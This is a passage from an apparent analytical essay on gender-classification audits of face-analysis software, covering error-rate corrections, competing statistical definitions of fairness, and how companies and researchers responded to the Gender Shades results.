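Gupta and Brown recognize that DeepFace may do worse on generated faces than on real ones. One of them checked 50 random pictures by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48. They admit this is a small check by a single person, but argue that only errors of "an implausible magnitude" could explain a result as lopsided as 76.4 per cent.

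Their argument works for the overall result. Two disagreements in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent. Even if 14 per cent of the pictures showed women whom DeepFace had labelled male, men would still make up about 62 per cent. The argument is weaker for the more surprising finding about occupations that mostly employ women. There, the male majority disappears if 7.6 per cent of the pictures show mislabelled women, and the check can't rule out that rate.

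The comparison between versions is also doubtful, because DeepFace was 25 percentage points better at recognizing women in Doh and colleagues' images from version 3.5 than in those from version 2.1. DeepFace labelled 77.3 per cent of the people from version 2.1 male and 70.1 per cent of those from version 3 Medium, which suggests that the share of women rose. Correcting each count with the nearest available error rates would give a fall instead, from 44 per cent women to 39 per cent.

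These corrected figures are only illustrations, because Doh and colleagues used portraits cropped to the face, while Gupta and Brown's prompts often asked for people at work, and version 3.5 isn't the same as 3 Medium. Some of the largest differences would remain after correction. DeepFace labelled 22 per cent of version 2.1's social workers as female. The corrected share would be about 43 per cent, still far below the 82 per cent of American social workers who are women.

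The women in these pictures don't exist, so the danger is that someone acts on the wrong count. If a developer adjusted version 2.1 until DeepFace labelled equal numbers of the people in its pictures as women and men, about 98 per cent of them would be women at these error rates.

### What it is like to be mislabelled

Little direct evidence exists about how people experience a wrong label from software. Hamidi and colleagues interviewed people about imagined systems. The women who complained about Giggle described real refusals, but nobody surveyed them systematically. No study appears to have followed people a classifier mislabelled and compared them with people it labelled correctly.

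The experience also depends on whether the person finds out. Someone who fails a selfie check knows at once that something has gone wrong, but a woman passing a shop whose camera counts her as a man never learns of it. If nobody reads the label or traces the total back to her, it is hard to see how the label could humiliate her. A critic could answer that the company has still treated her as someone she isn't, and that people can be wronged without knowing it. On that view, though, the wrong doesn't depend on the distress people report, so a survey could not settle whether she was wronged.

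The same error may affect trans people differently from others. A cisgender woman who is labeled male may find it absurd or insulting. For a trans woman, as Keyes argues, it may repeat a mistake she already meets in most other parts of life. Darker-skinned women could likewise see a familiar pattern when a product fails for them but works for everybody else. The last two reactions seem plausible, but nobody appears to have measured how common or severe they are.

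### From an error rate to a harm

A rough formula makes clear what has to be added to an error rate before it measures allocative harm:

Harm to a group = n × e × d × (1 − c) × L

Here n is the number of times the software scans members of the group, and e is its error rate for them. d is the share of wrong labels that change a decision, c is the share that someone corrects in time, and L is the average loss from each uncorrected error. Of these five quantities, the audits measured only e.

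A group with a higher error rate can still have fewer people mislabelled if fewer of its members are scanned. Women make up about 15 per cent of people arrested, according to figures that the National Physical Laboratory used. If police ran a classifier with Microsoft's 2017 error rates on 1,000 pictures with that mix, it would mislabel about 16 of the 150 women and 22 of the 850 men. More men would get a wrong label, even though the error rate is four times as high for women. Which group is worse off therefore depends on whether harm is measured by the number of people mislabelled or by the risk to each person per scan.

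The harm depends just as much on whether errors are corrected. If 10,000 women apply to join an app and it rejects 1,070 of them because the classifier mislabels them, 107 remain shut out if a support team promptly admits nine in ten, and all 1,070 do if the team ignores their messages. The loss per error also differs so much between uses, from a badly chosen advertisement to a locked door, that no single figure for L would be meaningful.

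An error gap alone therefore doesn't show how large a harm is. A 20-point gap in an advertising screen may matter less than a one-point gap in a check that controls entry to a shelter. The formula also leaves out representational harm and cases like the job advertisement, where correct labels cause the harm.

Critics of face analysis can reasonably reply that a gap in error rates can be wrong in itself. In 2017, IBM and Face++ sold classifiers that failed on about a third of darker-skinned women and on fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Two researchers discovered this using 1,270 portraits from public websites, so the companies could have discovered it too. Selling a product without checking whether it works for a large group of people arguably shows them less respect than others, even if nobody is shut out of an app. The error rates are direct evidence for this complaint. But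 the complaint is about how the companies behaved, so it is weaker against a company that tested its product carefully and tried but failed to close the gap.

The other reply is that a gap in error rates can be evidence of a risk before anyone has documented harm. Raji and Buolamwini published Kairos's error rate for darker-skinned women in January 2019. Giggle launched the following year with Kairos's software, and women of colour, the group the audit had identified as at risk, complained that it refused them. The complaints don't prove that the audit predicted how many there would be, and some of the critics knew about the audit when they judged the app. Still, a developer who had read the audit would have had good reason to test the software on darker-skinned women before using it to control access to the app.

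Waiting for documented harm would also take a long time, because the people affected rarely see enough to document it. Tickle saw only the message "User Blocked". She complained to the Australian Human Rights Commission in December 2021, but it took a trial, with Grover's testimony, to establish that the software had accepted her and a person had probably removed her. Without the lawsuit, her exclusion could easily have been mistaken for a classifier error.

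## Which errors should be equal

In 2017 Microsoft's classifier correctly labelled 89.3 per cent of the women in the parliamentary benchmark and 97.4 per cent of the men. Yet a customer who saw only the labels would have found "female" more reliable, since 96.5 per cent of the "female" labels were correct, compared with 91.7 per cent of the "male" labels. The first comparison uses recall and the second uses precision, both calculated from the same labels for 1,270 portraits. People have disagreed since 2016 about which kind of comparison shows unfairness.

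### Recall and precision under each other's names

Buolamwini and Gebru swap the labels for precision and recall in the table these figures come from. It prints 89.3 and 97.4 in the row for positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, and 96.5 and 91.7 in the row for true positive rate (TPR), or recall. The counts of 567 women and 703 men reveal the swap. Microsoft's figures fit either reading of the labels to within about a percentage point, but Face++'s fit only one. The table in this section compares the published figures for Face++, in per cent, with those each reading implies.

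| | If the "PPV" row is recall | If the "TPR" row is recall, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, calculated | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| Overall accuracy, published | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Precision of "female", calculated | 98.9 | 84.3 |
| Precision of "female", published | 98.9 | 78.7 |

If the "PPV" row actually reports recall, Face++ labelled about 446 women and 5 men female. That makes 98.9 per cent of its female labels correct, which is exactly the figure in the other row. If the row names were correct as printed, Face++ labelled about 561 women and 105 men female, and the published precision would be more than five points too low.

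The headline error rates still hold, because Buolamwini and Gebru calculated them from the row that is really recall. But they are mistaken in writing that Face++'s false positive rate for women is more than 13 times its rate for men. The figures behind this claim, 14.9 and 1.1 per cent, are the shares of "male" and "female" labels that were wrong. By the usual definition, the false positive rate for "female" is the share of men who got that label, 0.7 per cent, and the rate for "male" is the share of women who got that label, 21.3 per cent.

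This is an easy mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also defines the false positive rate as a share of the people who got the label, when it should be a share of the people who should not have got it. Long (2020) points out in *Fairness in machine learning* that ordinary English hardly separates the two. The phrase "equal rates of people wrongly labelled male" could mean either.

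### Five definitions of equality

As before, h(X) is the label, Y the true answer and A the group. S is the score, from 0 to 1. Each of the following criteria requires some probability to be the same for every group a.

Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, require the label to be equally common in every group:

P(h(X) = female | A = a)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, rejected this criterion. Besides ruling out a perfect classifier, it allows a company to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. They proposed equal opportunity, which compares only people who ought to get the label:

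P(h(X) = female | Y = female, A = a)

For a gender classifier this is recall for women. Equalized odds, their stricter criterion, also requires the false female rate to be equal:

P(h(X) = female | Y = male, A = a)

Predictive parity starts from the label and compares precision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it for a "high risk" label on criminal defendants, and the version for "female" is

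P(Y = female | h(X) = female, A = a)

Calibration makes the same demand of every score. Among people who score 0.8, for instance, the share of women should be the same in each group:

P(Y = female | S = s, A = a)

A stronger version, calibration within groups, also requires that share to equal the score, so that 80 per cent of the people who score 0.8 are women.

As the invented test of 200 people showed, demographic parity and equalized odds are useless when the groups are women and men. The other three criteria are no better. Equal opportunity is half of equalized odds, so it is useless too. Predictive parity fails if the classifier labels even one man female, because "female" is always right among women and always wrong among men. Calibration within groups would require every woman to score 1 and every man 0. That leaves comparisons between two different mistakes, such as the false male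 rate and the false female rate, or between the precision of the two labels.

All five work normally when the groups are skin types or ages.

### Face++ under each definition

Buolamwini and Gebru's published error rate for Face++ on lighter-skinned women needs correcting before the system's results can be compared by skin type. Their table gives 6.0 per cent, or 18 of the 296 women. But the same table gives 4.7 per cent for all lighter-skinned people, which means 32 errors, and only 3 of those were on men. The other 29 were on women, which makes their error rate 9.8 per cent. The precision of "male" among lighter-skinned people, 92.9 per cent, leads to the same number. Face++'s error rate was therefore about three and a half times as high for darker-skinned women as for lighter-skinned women, rather than the nearly six times implied by the printed figure.

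With that correction, these are Face++'s results from 2017, in per cent:

| Criterion | What it compares | Darker-skinned | Lighter-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | People labelled "female" | 30.5 | 39.7 |
| Equal opportunity | Women labelled "female" | 65.5 | 90.2 |
| Equalized odds (in addition) | Men labelled "female" | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Predictive parity for "female" | "Female" labels that are correct | 98.8 | 98.9 |
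| Predictive parity for "male" | "Male" labels that are correct | 76.6 | 92.9 |

Face++ almost perfectly satisfies predictive parity for "female" but fails equal opportunity by about 25 points. If an app for women used it to screen users, the software would refuse a third of the darker-skinned women and a tenth of the lighter-skinned ones. An owner who looked only at the people admitted might still conclude that it treated everybody alike, because nearly all of them would be women, whatever their skin colour.

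Predictive parity also depends on which label the tester checks. For COMPAS-style risk scores, which courts use to judge defendants, "high risk" is the label that matters. A gender classifier has no such natural choice, and for "male" Face++ fails by 16 points. Calibration can't be checked at all, because Face++ returned no scores. (With only two possible outputs, it would amount to predictive parity for both labels, and Face++ would fail.)

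Equal selection rates is the least useful criterion here. Face++ could have met it by labelling 54 more darker-skinned men female, without correctly labelling any more women. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* still scores classifiers partly on "disparate impact", one group's selection rate divided by another's, and applies a rule of thumb from US employment law that a ratio below 0.8 may be discriminatory. IBM's 2017 classifier passes that test, although it mislabelled more than a third of the darker-skinned women. It labelled about 36.5 per cent of darker-skinned and 40.6 per cent of lighter-skinned people female, a ratio of 0.90, partly because the darker-skinned men it mislabelled female offset some of the women it mislabelled male. The employment rule is also meant for selections that benefit people, such as hiring, and neither gender label is a benefit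 in itself.

### Why the impossibility theorems matter little here

Many accounts of algorithmic fairness start from a proof that nobody can satisfy all the criteria at once. The proof followed a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the US newsroom ProPublica compared the tool's false positive rates in a Florida county. It reported that, among defendants who had not been rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5 per cent of white defendants. The company that made COMPAS compared precision instead, and replied that its "high risk" label was equally reliable for both groups.

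*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that the conflict is general. It considers three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who have the trait, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the trait is equally common in both groups (equal base rates). A score that nearly meets all three must come close to one of those two cases.

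Chouldechova gets a similar result from one equation. In the terms used for gender classifiers, with p for the share of women in a group, it reads

False female rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

where precision and recall are those of the label "female". If two groups have the same precision and recall but different shares of women, their false female rates must differ.

The difference between the groups' false positive rates depends on p / (1 − p), where p is the share of a group that is rearrested. In the Florida data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were rearrested, so this factor is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If 60 per cent of the people labelled high risk in each group are later rearrested, and the label catches 65 per cent of those who are rearrested, the false positive rates must be 45 per cent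 for black defendants and 28 per cent for white defendants.

In the parliamentary benchmark, women are 46.0 per cent of the darker-skinned people and 43.5 per cent of the lighter-skinned ones, so the ratios of women to men are 0.85 and 0.77. A classifier with 95 per cent precision and recall in both groups would misclassify 4.3 per cent of darker-skinned men and 3.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men as women. This small difference is the only unavoidable conflict between the measures, and it can't account for a 25-point gap in recall.

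The share of women varies more with age. In NIST's visa photographs, women were 45 per cent of the people in their thirties and 56 per cent of those aged 81 to 90. Even so, if a classifier mislabelled 3 per cent of women and 3 per cent of men at every age, its precision for "female" would be 96.3 per cent in the younger group and 97.7 per cent in the older one. The difference is small because the classifier is accurate, and so close to Kleinberg and colleagues' other exception, perfect prediction.

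Equal base rates remove an obstacle to meeting all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, but they don't make a classifier accurate. If two groups were each 45 per cent women, a classifier that gave everybody a score of 0.45 would meet all three conditions without being able to tell women from men.

### Hellman and Long on error rates

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. She says precision concerns what to believe about a person who has received a given score, while error rates are relevant to how people should be treated. Because fairness is usually about treatment, she considers precision the wrong measure. She pays particular attention to the balance between false positives and false negatives. In her view, a difference in this balance between groups is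 a reason to suspect unfairness, though it isn't unfair in itself. The software may rely on biased data or compound an earlier injustice.

The ratio of women to men mislabelled is a useful warning sign for Face++, which mislabelled about 47 women for every man among darker-skinned people and about 10 among lighter-skinned people. The ratio is misleading for IBM's classifier, which mislabelled 94 women and 38 men among darker-skinned people, or about 2.5 women per man, and 21 women and one man among lighter-skinned people. By this measure, IBM's errors were more lopsided among lighter-skinned people, even though a darker-skinned woman was about five times as likely to be mislabelled as a lighter-skinned one. The ratio doesn't show how many errors there are, and IBM's ratio for lighter-skinned people is also unreliable because it depends on a single mislabelled man.

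Long goes further than Hellman's caution and argues that unequal false positive rates don't measure unfairness at all. His main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in Section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher uses the same standard for both, and 80 per cent of the Bs in each are deserved. Section 1 gets 10 Bs, 2 of them wrong, so 2 of its 20 A students (10 per cent) receive a B. Section 2 gets 20 Bs, 4 of them wrong, so 4 of its 10 A students (40 per cent) do. Filbert, one of those four, complains that A students in his section had four times the risk. Long thinks the complaint fails because the same paper would have been graded by the same standard in Section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there. He therefore has no complaint of unfairness between the sections, and if nobody in a group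 has a complaint, the procedure isn't unfair to the group.

Different base rates explain Filbert's 40 per cent, but they explain almost none of the corresponding figure for a darker-skinned woman whom Face++ mislabelled, because the darker-skinned and lighter-skinned groups have almost the same share of women. She has good reason to wish the software treated her as it treats lighter-skinned women.

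Long's standard leads to the same verdict on Face++. He considers calibration necessary for fairness when errors harm everyone equally, because using a miscalibrated score amounts to setting a different threshold for each group. Of the darker-skinned people whom Face++ labelled male, 23 per cent were women, compared with 7 per cent of the lighter-skinned people with that label. If darker faces did score closer to the male end of the scale, as the error rates suggest, Face++ in effect required stronger evidence to label a darker-skinned woman female than a lighter-skinned one.

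They diverge when the groups contain very different shares of women. For example, a hypothetical classifier might use the background of a picture as well as the face. Its pictures show 10 women and 90 men on a building site, and 90 women and 10 men on a hospital ward. In both places, half of the women's faces and half of the men's are too blurred to read. The classifier gives the blurred people a score of 0.1 on the site and 0.9 on the ward, which matches the share of women among them in each place.

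| | Women labelled male | Men labelled female | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building site | 5 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 95% |
| Hospital ward | 0 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 95% |

Although the scores are perfectly calibrated, half of the women on the site get the wrong label, while none of those on the ward do. The developer could correct this by changing the labels of blurred people on the site, but that would mislabel 45 men to get 5 women right. Long would think that the difference is not unfair and that removing it would do considerable harm. But Hellman's worry about compounding an injustice seems to apply. If women are rare on building sites partly because employers kept them out, their rarity now leads the software to mislabel half of those who work there.

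Long's argument also may not transfer fully to gender. He holds that a person's risk of error is the chance that someone with the same score is mislabelled, which is 10 per cent for a blurred face on the site. That makes sense for a defendant, since nobody knows yet who will be rearrested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes predictions of this kind from reports of a present fact, such as whether the person holding a phone owns it. Gender identity is a present fact, and the person in front of the camera usually knows it. A woman on the site who wants to know how likely the software is to get her wrong is asking about its error rate for women, which is 50 per cent, rather than its error rate for everyone with a blurred face.

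Long accepts something close to this in another case. If an organizer knows which people are short enough for a caving trip but has too few places for them, fairness requires a lottery that gives eligible men and women equal chances. He suggests that equal error rates look attractive because they resemble that lottery, but that a real decision-maker doesn't know who is eligible. A company using a gender classifier doesn't know the correct label either, but the person being classified does. That seems enough to make error rates matter somewhat in themselves, although it would hardly justify mislabelling 45 men.

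Even on Long's view, error rates can matter indirectly. They can reveal miscalibration, and a high rate can do damage that no single error does, because each mistake may do more harm when there are more of them in the same community. For example, an app that refuses a third of darker-skinned women may end up with so few of them that those it admits leave.

### Whether calibration is enough

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Brian Hedden reviewed eleven statistical criteria in 2021 and regards only calibration within groups as necessary for fairness. Without it, the same score would be different evidence about different people. He would presumably reach Long's verdict on Face++'s labels.

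In a 2025 paper that the encyclopedia summarizes, Lily Hu objects that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will be miscalibrated for others unless it is perfect. For example, a company could adjust a gender classifier's scores until they meant the same for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people, but they might still mean something different for women with short hair, whom IBM's 2018 classifier mislabelled more often in both groups.

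Benjamin Eva, also cited there, proposes instead that each group's average score should match how common the trait is in that group. If Face++'s labels count as scores of 1 for female and 0 for male, its average for darker-skinned people is 30.5 per cent, well below the true share of 46.0. The gap is smaller for lighter-skinned people (39.7 against 43.5). But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so a classifier that mislabelled 50 women and 50 men would match the true share exactly.

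### When unequal error rates mislead

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives a statistical reason for distrusting comparisons of error rates. Suppose a court knows each defendant's true risk and detains everyone above the same threshold. If one group has more people just above the threshold and another has more people far below it, their false positive rates will differ even though the court applied the same standard to everyone. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, while discrimination would show up at the threshold itself.

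Their remedy is to estimate the risk as well as possible and then apply a threshold that reflects what each mistake costs. For a gender classifier, if correct labels cost nothing, the label should be "female" when

P(female) ≥ cost of labelling a man female / (cost of labelling a man female + cost of labelling a woman male)

If letting a man into a women's locker room is four times as bad as turning a woman away, the system should admit only people whose probability of being a woman is above 0.8. Women's error rate will then probably be higher than men's, by design. Corbett-Davies and Goel would not call that a defect, so when women are compared with men, their approach gives a different answer from a demand for equal error rates. I don't think a critic could dismiss their approach just by pointing to the gap. The critic would have to show that the two errors were weighted wrongly.

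The same reasoning does little to excuse the gap between skin types. Infra-marginality justifies a difference in error rates when the cases themselves differ in how uncertain they are. A photograph of a baby may contain no sign of its gender, so a high error rate on babies is no evidence that anybody did anything wrong. But the parliamentary portraits were clear official photographs of adults. By August 2018 Face++ had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women from 34.5 to 4.1 per cent on the same pictures, so the pictures already contained the information needed to avoid most of the earlier errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel appear to agree. They cite Buolamwini and Gebru's results as a likely case of sample bias, meaning training data that don't represent the people on whom a company uses the software.

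They also show that a low error rate can result from poor information. In the Florida data, they deliberately made the risk estimates for black defendants less precise by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. This lowered the false positive rate for black defendants, but it reached the white defendants' level only when the estimates were barely better than chance. Face++'s results for men are a milder example. It labelled 0.7 per cent of darker-skinned men and 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men as female, which looks like equal treatment. If its scores for darker faces were skewed towards "male", it labelled those men correctly partly because of the same fault that made it mislabel a third of darker-skinned women.

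### The group with the most errors

A worst-group standard ignores gaps and asks how high the error rate is for the group that fares worst. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention a method of this kind, by Hashimoto and colleagues (2018), which limits the worst-case error for groups that the developer need not name in advance. If e(g) is the error rate for group g, the developer tries to make

max e(g) over all groups g

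as small as possible. On the 2017 results this favours Microsoft, whose worst rate was 20.8 per cent, over Face++ and IBM, at 34.5 and 34.7.

The standard and average accuracy can rank classifiers differently. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* reports recall for women and men of five racial groups after training the same kind of classifier on three collections of photographs. The averages below weight these ten groups equally, and all figures are percentages.

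| Training photographs | Black women | Black men | Lowest of the ten groups | Average of the ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 55.0 | 92.5 | 55.0 (Black women) | 78.5 |
| FairFace | 65.0 | 75.8 | 65.0 (Black women) | 75.0 |
| BalancedFace | 72.1 | 73.5 | 71.5 (Southeast Asian men) | 76.1 |

A developer who wanted the highest average would choose UTKFace, and one who followed the worst-group standard would choose BalancedFace. Six of the ten groups did worse with BalancedFace than with UTKFace. (The test photographs probably differed too, so the comparison illustrates the choice better than it settles it.)

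The result also depends on how finely the tester divides people into groups. Among women with the darkest skin, two of the 2017 products had error rates of about 47 per cent. Testing smaller groups can reveal failures that are averaged out in larger ones, but small groups can also have high error rates by chance, up to 100 per cent for a group of one misclassified person.

### Equality by making some people worse off

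Face++ could have achieved equal opportunity between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women by deliberately mislabelling 73 more lighter-skinned women. Both groups would then have had an error rate of about 34.5 per cent, and the darker-skinned women would have gained nothing.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many current fairness measures lead to what philosophers call levelling down, either by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst. They trace the problem to measures that record only how performance is distributed between groups, a tendency they call "strict egalitarianism by default". Levelling down defeats the field's usual purpose of improving outcomes for disadvantaged people. They leave open the possibility that it could be right in some cases, but find that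 researchers don't currently do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it.

Standard methods for equalizing error rates can come close to mislabelling people on purpose, though no company is likely to set out to do that. Hardt and colleagues show how to adjust a finished classifier when only its labels are available, by changing some of them at random within each group. To raise recall for darker-skinned women to 90 per cent this way, Face++ would have had to change about 72 per cent of the "male" labels on darker-skinned people to "female". That would have corrected some 67 women and mislabelled about 227 men. Making the labels of lighter-skinned women worse would have caused far fewer new errors, so a method that minimized total errors would tend to do that instead. With access to the classifier's scores, the company could have raised recall with fewer new errors by moving the threshold.

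Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found a similar difficulty with calibrated scores and called their findings "unsettling". Developers can keep scores calibrated and equalize one error rate, but any method of doing both is no better than randomizing some of an existing classifier's predictions.

Hardt and colleagues defend a fairness requirement on the grounds that it gives the company a reason to collect better data. Errors would otherwise hurt only the people the classifier serves badly, but under the requirement they also hurt the company, because its product is less accurate for everyone until it collects that data. Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that this works for false positive rates in courts, where better data would not remove the difference in base rates. Their objection is weaker for gender classifiers across skin types, since base rates are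 nearly equal and better training can close most of the gap in error rates. The incentive still may not work, and if the company does nothing, lighter-skinned women will be misclassified more often than they would have been without the requirement.

Most real cases combine gains for one group with losses for another. The recall gap between Black men and Black women was 37.5 points for the classifier trained on UTKFace and 1.4 points for the one trained on BalancedFace. Black women's recall was 17 points higher with BalancedFace and Black men's was 19 points lower, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from doing worse on men. This is an improvement by a worst-group standard, because the lowest rate rose substantially. Someone who cares only about the gap would also approve, but would have been just as satisfied if Black women's recall had stayed at 55 per cent and Black men's had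 fallen to match it.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose to judge classifiers by harm instead. For gender labels, that changes what counts as levelling down, because a correct label isn't always good for the person labelled. In an app for women, every additional mislabelled woman is worse off. On a screen that shows engineering jobs only to people it labels male, the 73 additional mislabelled lighter-skinned women would see an advertisement that a more accurate classifier would have hidden.

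The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Seth Lazar and Jake Stone a standard that avoids levelling down. Under this standard, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it for that group without unreasonably compromising its predictions for the advantaged one. Applying it requires evidence about what was possible, which a single audit can't supply. The August 2018 re-test of Face++ provided some of this evidence. The error rate fell by 30 percentage points for darker-skinned women and also fell for lighter-skinned men, from 0.8 to 0.5 per cent. It is harder to say whether the company could have done this by the spring of 2017, but nothing in the results suggests that it would have made the system less accurate for lighter-skinned men.

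## What companies and lawmakers did with the results

Buolamwini and Gebru privately told Face++, IBM and Microsoft how badly their classifiers performed, and all three companies released new versions. Face++ released its improved classifier about six months after the notice. Later, IBM left the business and Microsoft withdrew its gender labels. Amazon, whose product Raji and Buolamwini tested in 2018, kept its labels and added a warning. None of the main rules that apply in the EU, the US and the UK sets a limit on the gap in error rates between women and men.

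### Private notice and public naming

On 19 December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ with the companies' names removed. The New York Times published the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on 24 February, along with the results IBM had reported for the new version of its classifier.

This procedure, called coordinated disclosure, comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor first, allows some time for a repair and then publishes. In security, the delay protects users from criminals who could exploit an unfixed flaw. Publishing error rates doesn't create that risk, so here the delay mainly gave the companies time to check the results and prepare a fix or a response. It may also have made them less hostile to researchers who had tested their products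 uninvited.

Raji and Buolamwini later counted the days until each company released a new version. The dates below follow from their counts.

| Company | Days after the private notice | Date | Days after the public naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 23 February 2018 | 14 |
| Microsoft | 189 | 26 June 2018 | 137 |
| Face++ | 190 | 27 June 2018 | 138 |

Microsoft's date fits the press coverage, since Fortune (2018) reported the update on 27 June. The date for Face++ is less certain. Fortune wrote in the same article that Megvii, which makes Face++, had not said publicly whether it planned to improve its classifier. Either Megvii released the new version without announcing it, or the count is slightly off.

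### Whether publicity caused the changes

The speed of the releases is weak evidence that publicity caused them. IBM was the fastest, but it had started on its new model about half a year before the notice. Its chief architect told MIT News that the model used half a million images and a different neural network. The notice may still have affected when IBM released the model and which results it published.

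Microsoft and Face++ had about six months, which is long enough to retrain a classifier. But Microsoft or Face++ would probably have released a new version in 2018 anyway, because vendors frequently replace the models behind their online services. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, for example, list a new model for at least one feature in every year from 2017 to 2024.

The companies' statements about the updates are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, and reported improvements for the subgroups it had used. A company may want credit for responding to criticism even if it would have made the change anyway. Still, the announcements show that both companies knew the results and had started to measure their systems in the same way.

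The largest reductions in error were for darker-skinned women. These women accounted for most of each product's errors in 2017, so any large improvement would have shown up mostly among them, whether or not it was a direct response to the audit.

Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors at once adds pressure, because a company that does nothing looks worse as soon as a rival improves. This is plausible, and Microsoft and Face++ did put out their releases at nearly the same time, but two dates aren't enough evidence to establish it. Amazon and Kairos, the companies used for comparison in the re-test, had no earlier results on the same faces.

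Publicity probably changed what IBM and Microsoft measured and announced, and it may have led them to improve their systems sooner. Nobody can say how much of the drop in error rates would have happened without it. For Face++, timing is almost the only evidence of an effect, partly because Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language statements and American news reports.

### A million photographs from Flickr

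The companies that explained their improvements mostly credited better training data. In June 2018 IBM also promised data for other researchers. According to Axios' *IBM releases image data to improve facial recognition AI* (2018), one set would contain 36,000 faces divided equally among ethnicities, genders and ages. For another, IBM used the photographs' location tags to get a mix of countries.

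In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about one million photographs. According to *Diversity in Faces* (2019), IBM's researchers drew on a set of more than 100 million pictures that people had uploaded to Flickr, many under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. They acknowledged that Flickr's users were not a representative group and that the photographs might not be diverse.

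A licence from the photographer covers the copyright, but the person in the picture may not know about the licence. Raji and colleagues point out that neither the people who uploaded the photographs nor the people in them had agreed to be in a face recognition dataset.

IBM also had to label about a million faces for its attempt to make face analysis fairer. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, reports that both software and human workers inferred each person's age and gender. The people pictured had not been asked their gender, so the labels record perceived gender at best. If the labelling software made more mistakes on some women than on others, and no worker corrected them, those mistakes would end up in the data meant to expose them.

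IBM released its photo collection eleven months after its new classifier and five months after the re-test, so the re-test can't show whether the collection helped. IBM's classifier still mislabelled 17 per cent of darker-skinned women in the re-test, which gave the company a reason to keep collecting. But the case doesn't show that reducing the error gap requires taking photographs without consent. A company can pay people who agree to be photographed, as the National Physical Laboratory did when it recruited from acting agencies to test British police software, although this is slow and expensive for a million faces.

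Raji and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a startup made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to millions of citizens' faces through street cameras, airports and a national database. Better data may reduce errors for the people in it but may also make them easier to track.

Auditors have a similar problem. Raji and colleagues wanted equal numbers of Black and white celebrities in their test, but their source had far fewer pictures of Black people, so each of those pictures was about twice as likely to be used. The celebrities had not agreed to this either. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer gives out the parliamentary portraits because EU data protection law now covers many of them. It offers the classifiers' original responses instead, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Researchers can use those responses to check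 the 2017 calculations, but not to test a new product.

### Narrow audits and narrow fixes

Raji and Buolamwini described the re-test as evidence that audits work. But a year later, in *Saving Face*, they and four colleagues warned that an audit of one task, a few companies and a few groups gives companies a reason to fix only what it measures. Their own test, on celebrity photographs, covered five tasks. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst of the four subgroups.

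| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Celebrity's name | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Face detection | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon, which had both been publicly audited on gender, had their smallest gaps on that task, while Clarifai, which had not, had its largest. Raji and colleagues see this as support for their warning.

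The other rows fit this pattern less well. On age, smiles and detection, Clarifai had smaller gaps than Microsoft and Amazon, though nobody had audited any of the three companies on age or smiles. Amazon's detection gap was also below one point. A lack of public attention therefore isn't reliably associated with a large gap. The age results have a further weakness because the subgroups differed in age. The lighter-skinned women averaged 32 and the darker-skinned men 41, so a product that estimates some ages better than others would show a gap between subgroups even if it were equally accurate for people of the same age.

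The warning also applies to the choice of groups. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who could not start work because face software locked them out of their accounts. A company could equalize its results for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men without discovering this problem. They add that an audit can make a harmful task look acceptable, and give gender classification as an example of a task that is harmful even when the labels are correct.

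As a remedy, they propose examining how a company builds its product as well as what the product gets wrong. They compare this to tax authorities checking a company's procedures as well as the documents it submits. For their own study, they examined the lists of celebrities that two products could recognize. Of the people whose ethnicity they could determine, 74.5 per cent on Clarifai's list were white, compared with 37.3 per cent on Microsoft's. A test with 80 celebrities chosen in advance would not have revealed that difference.

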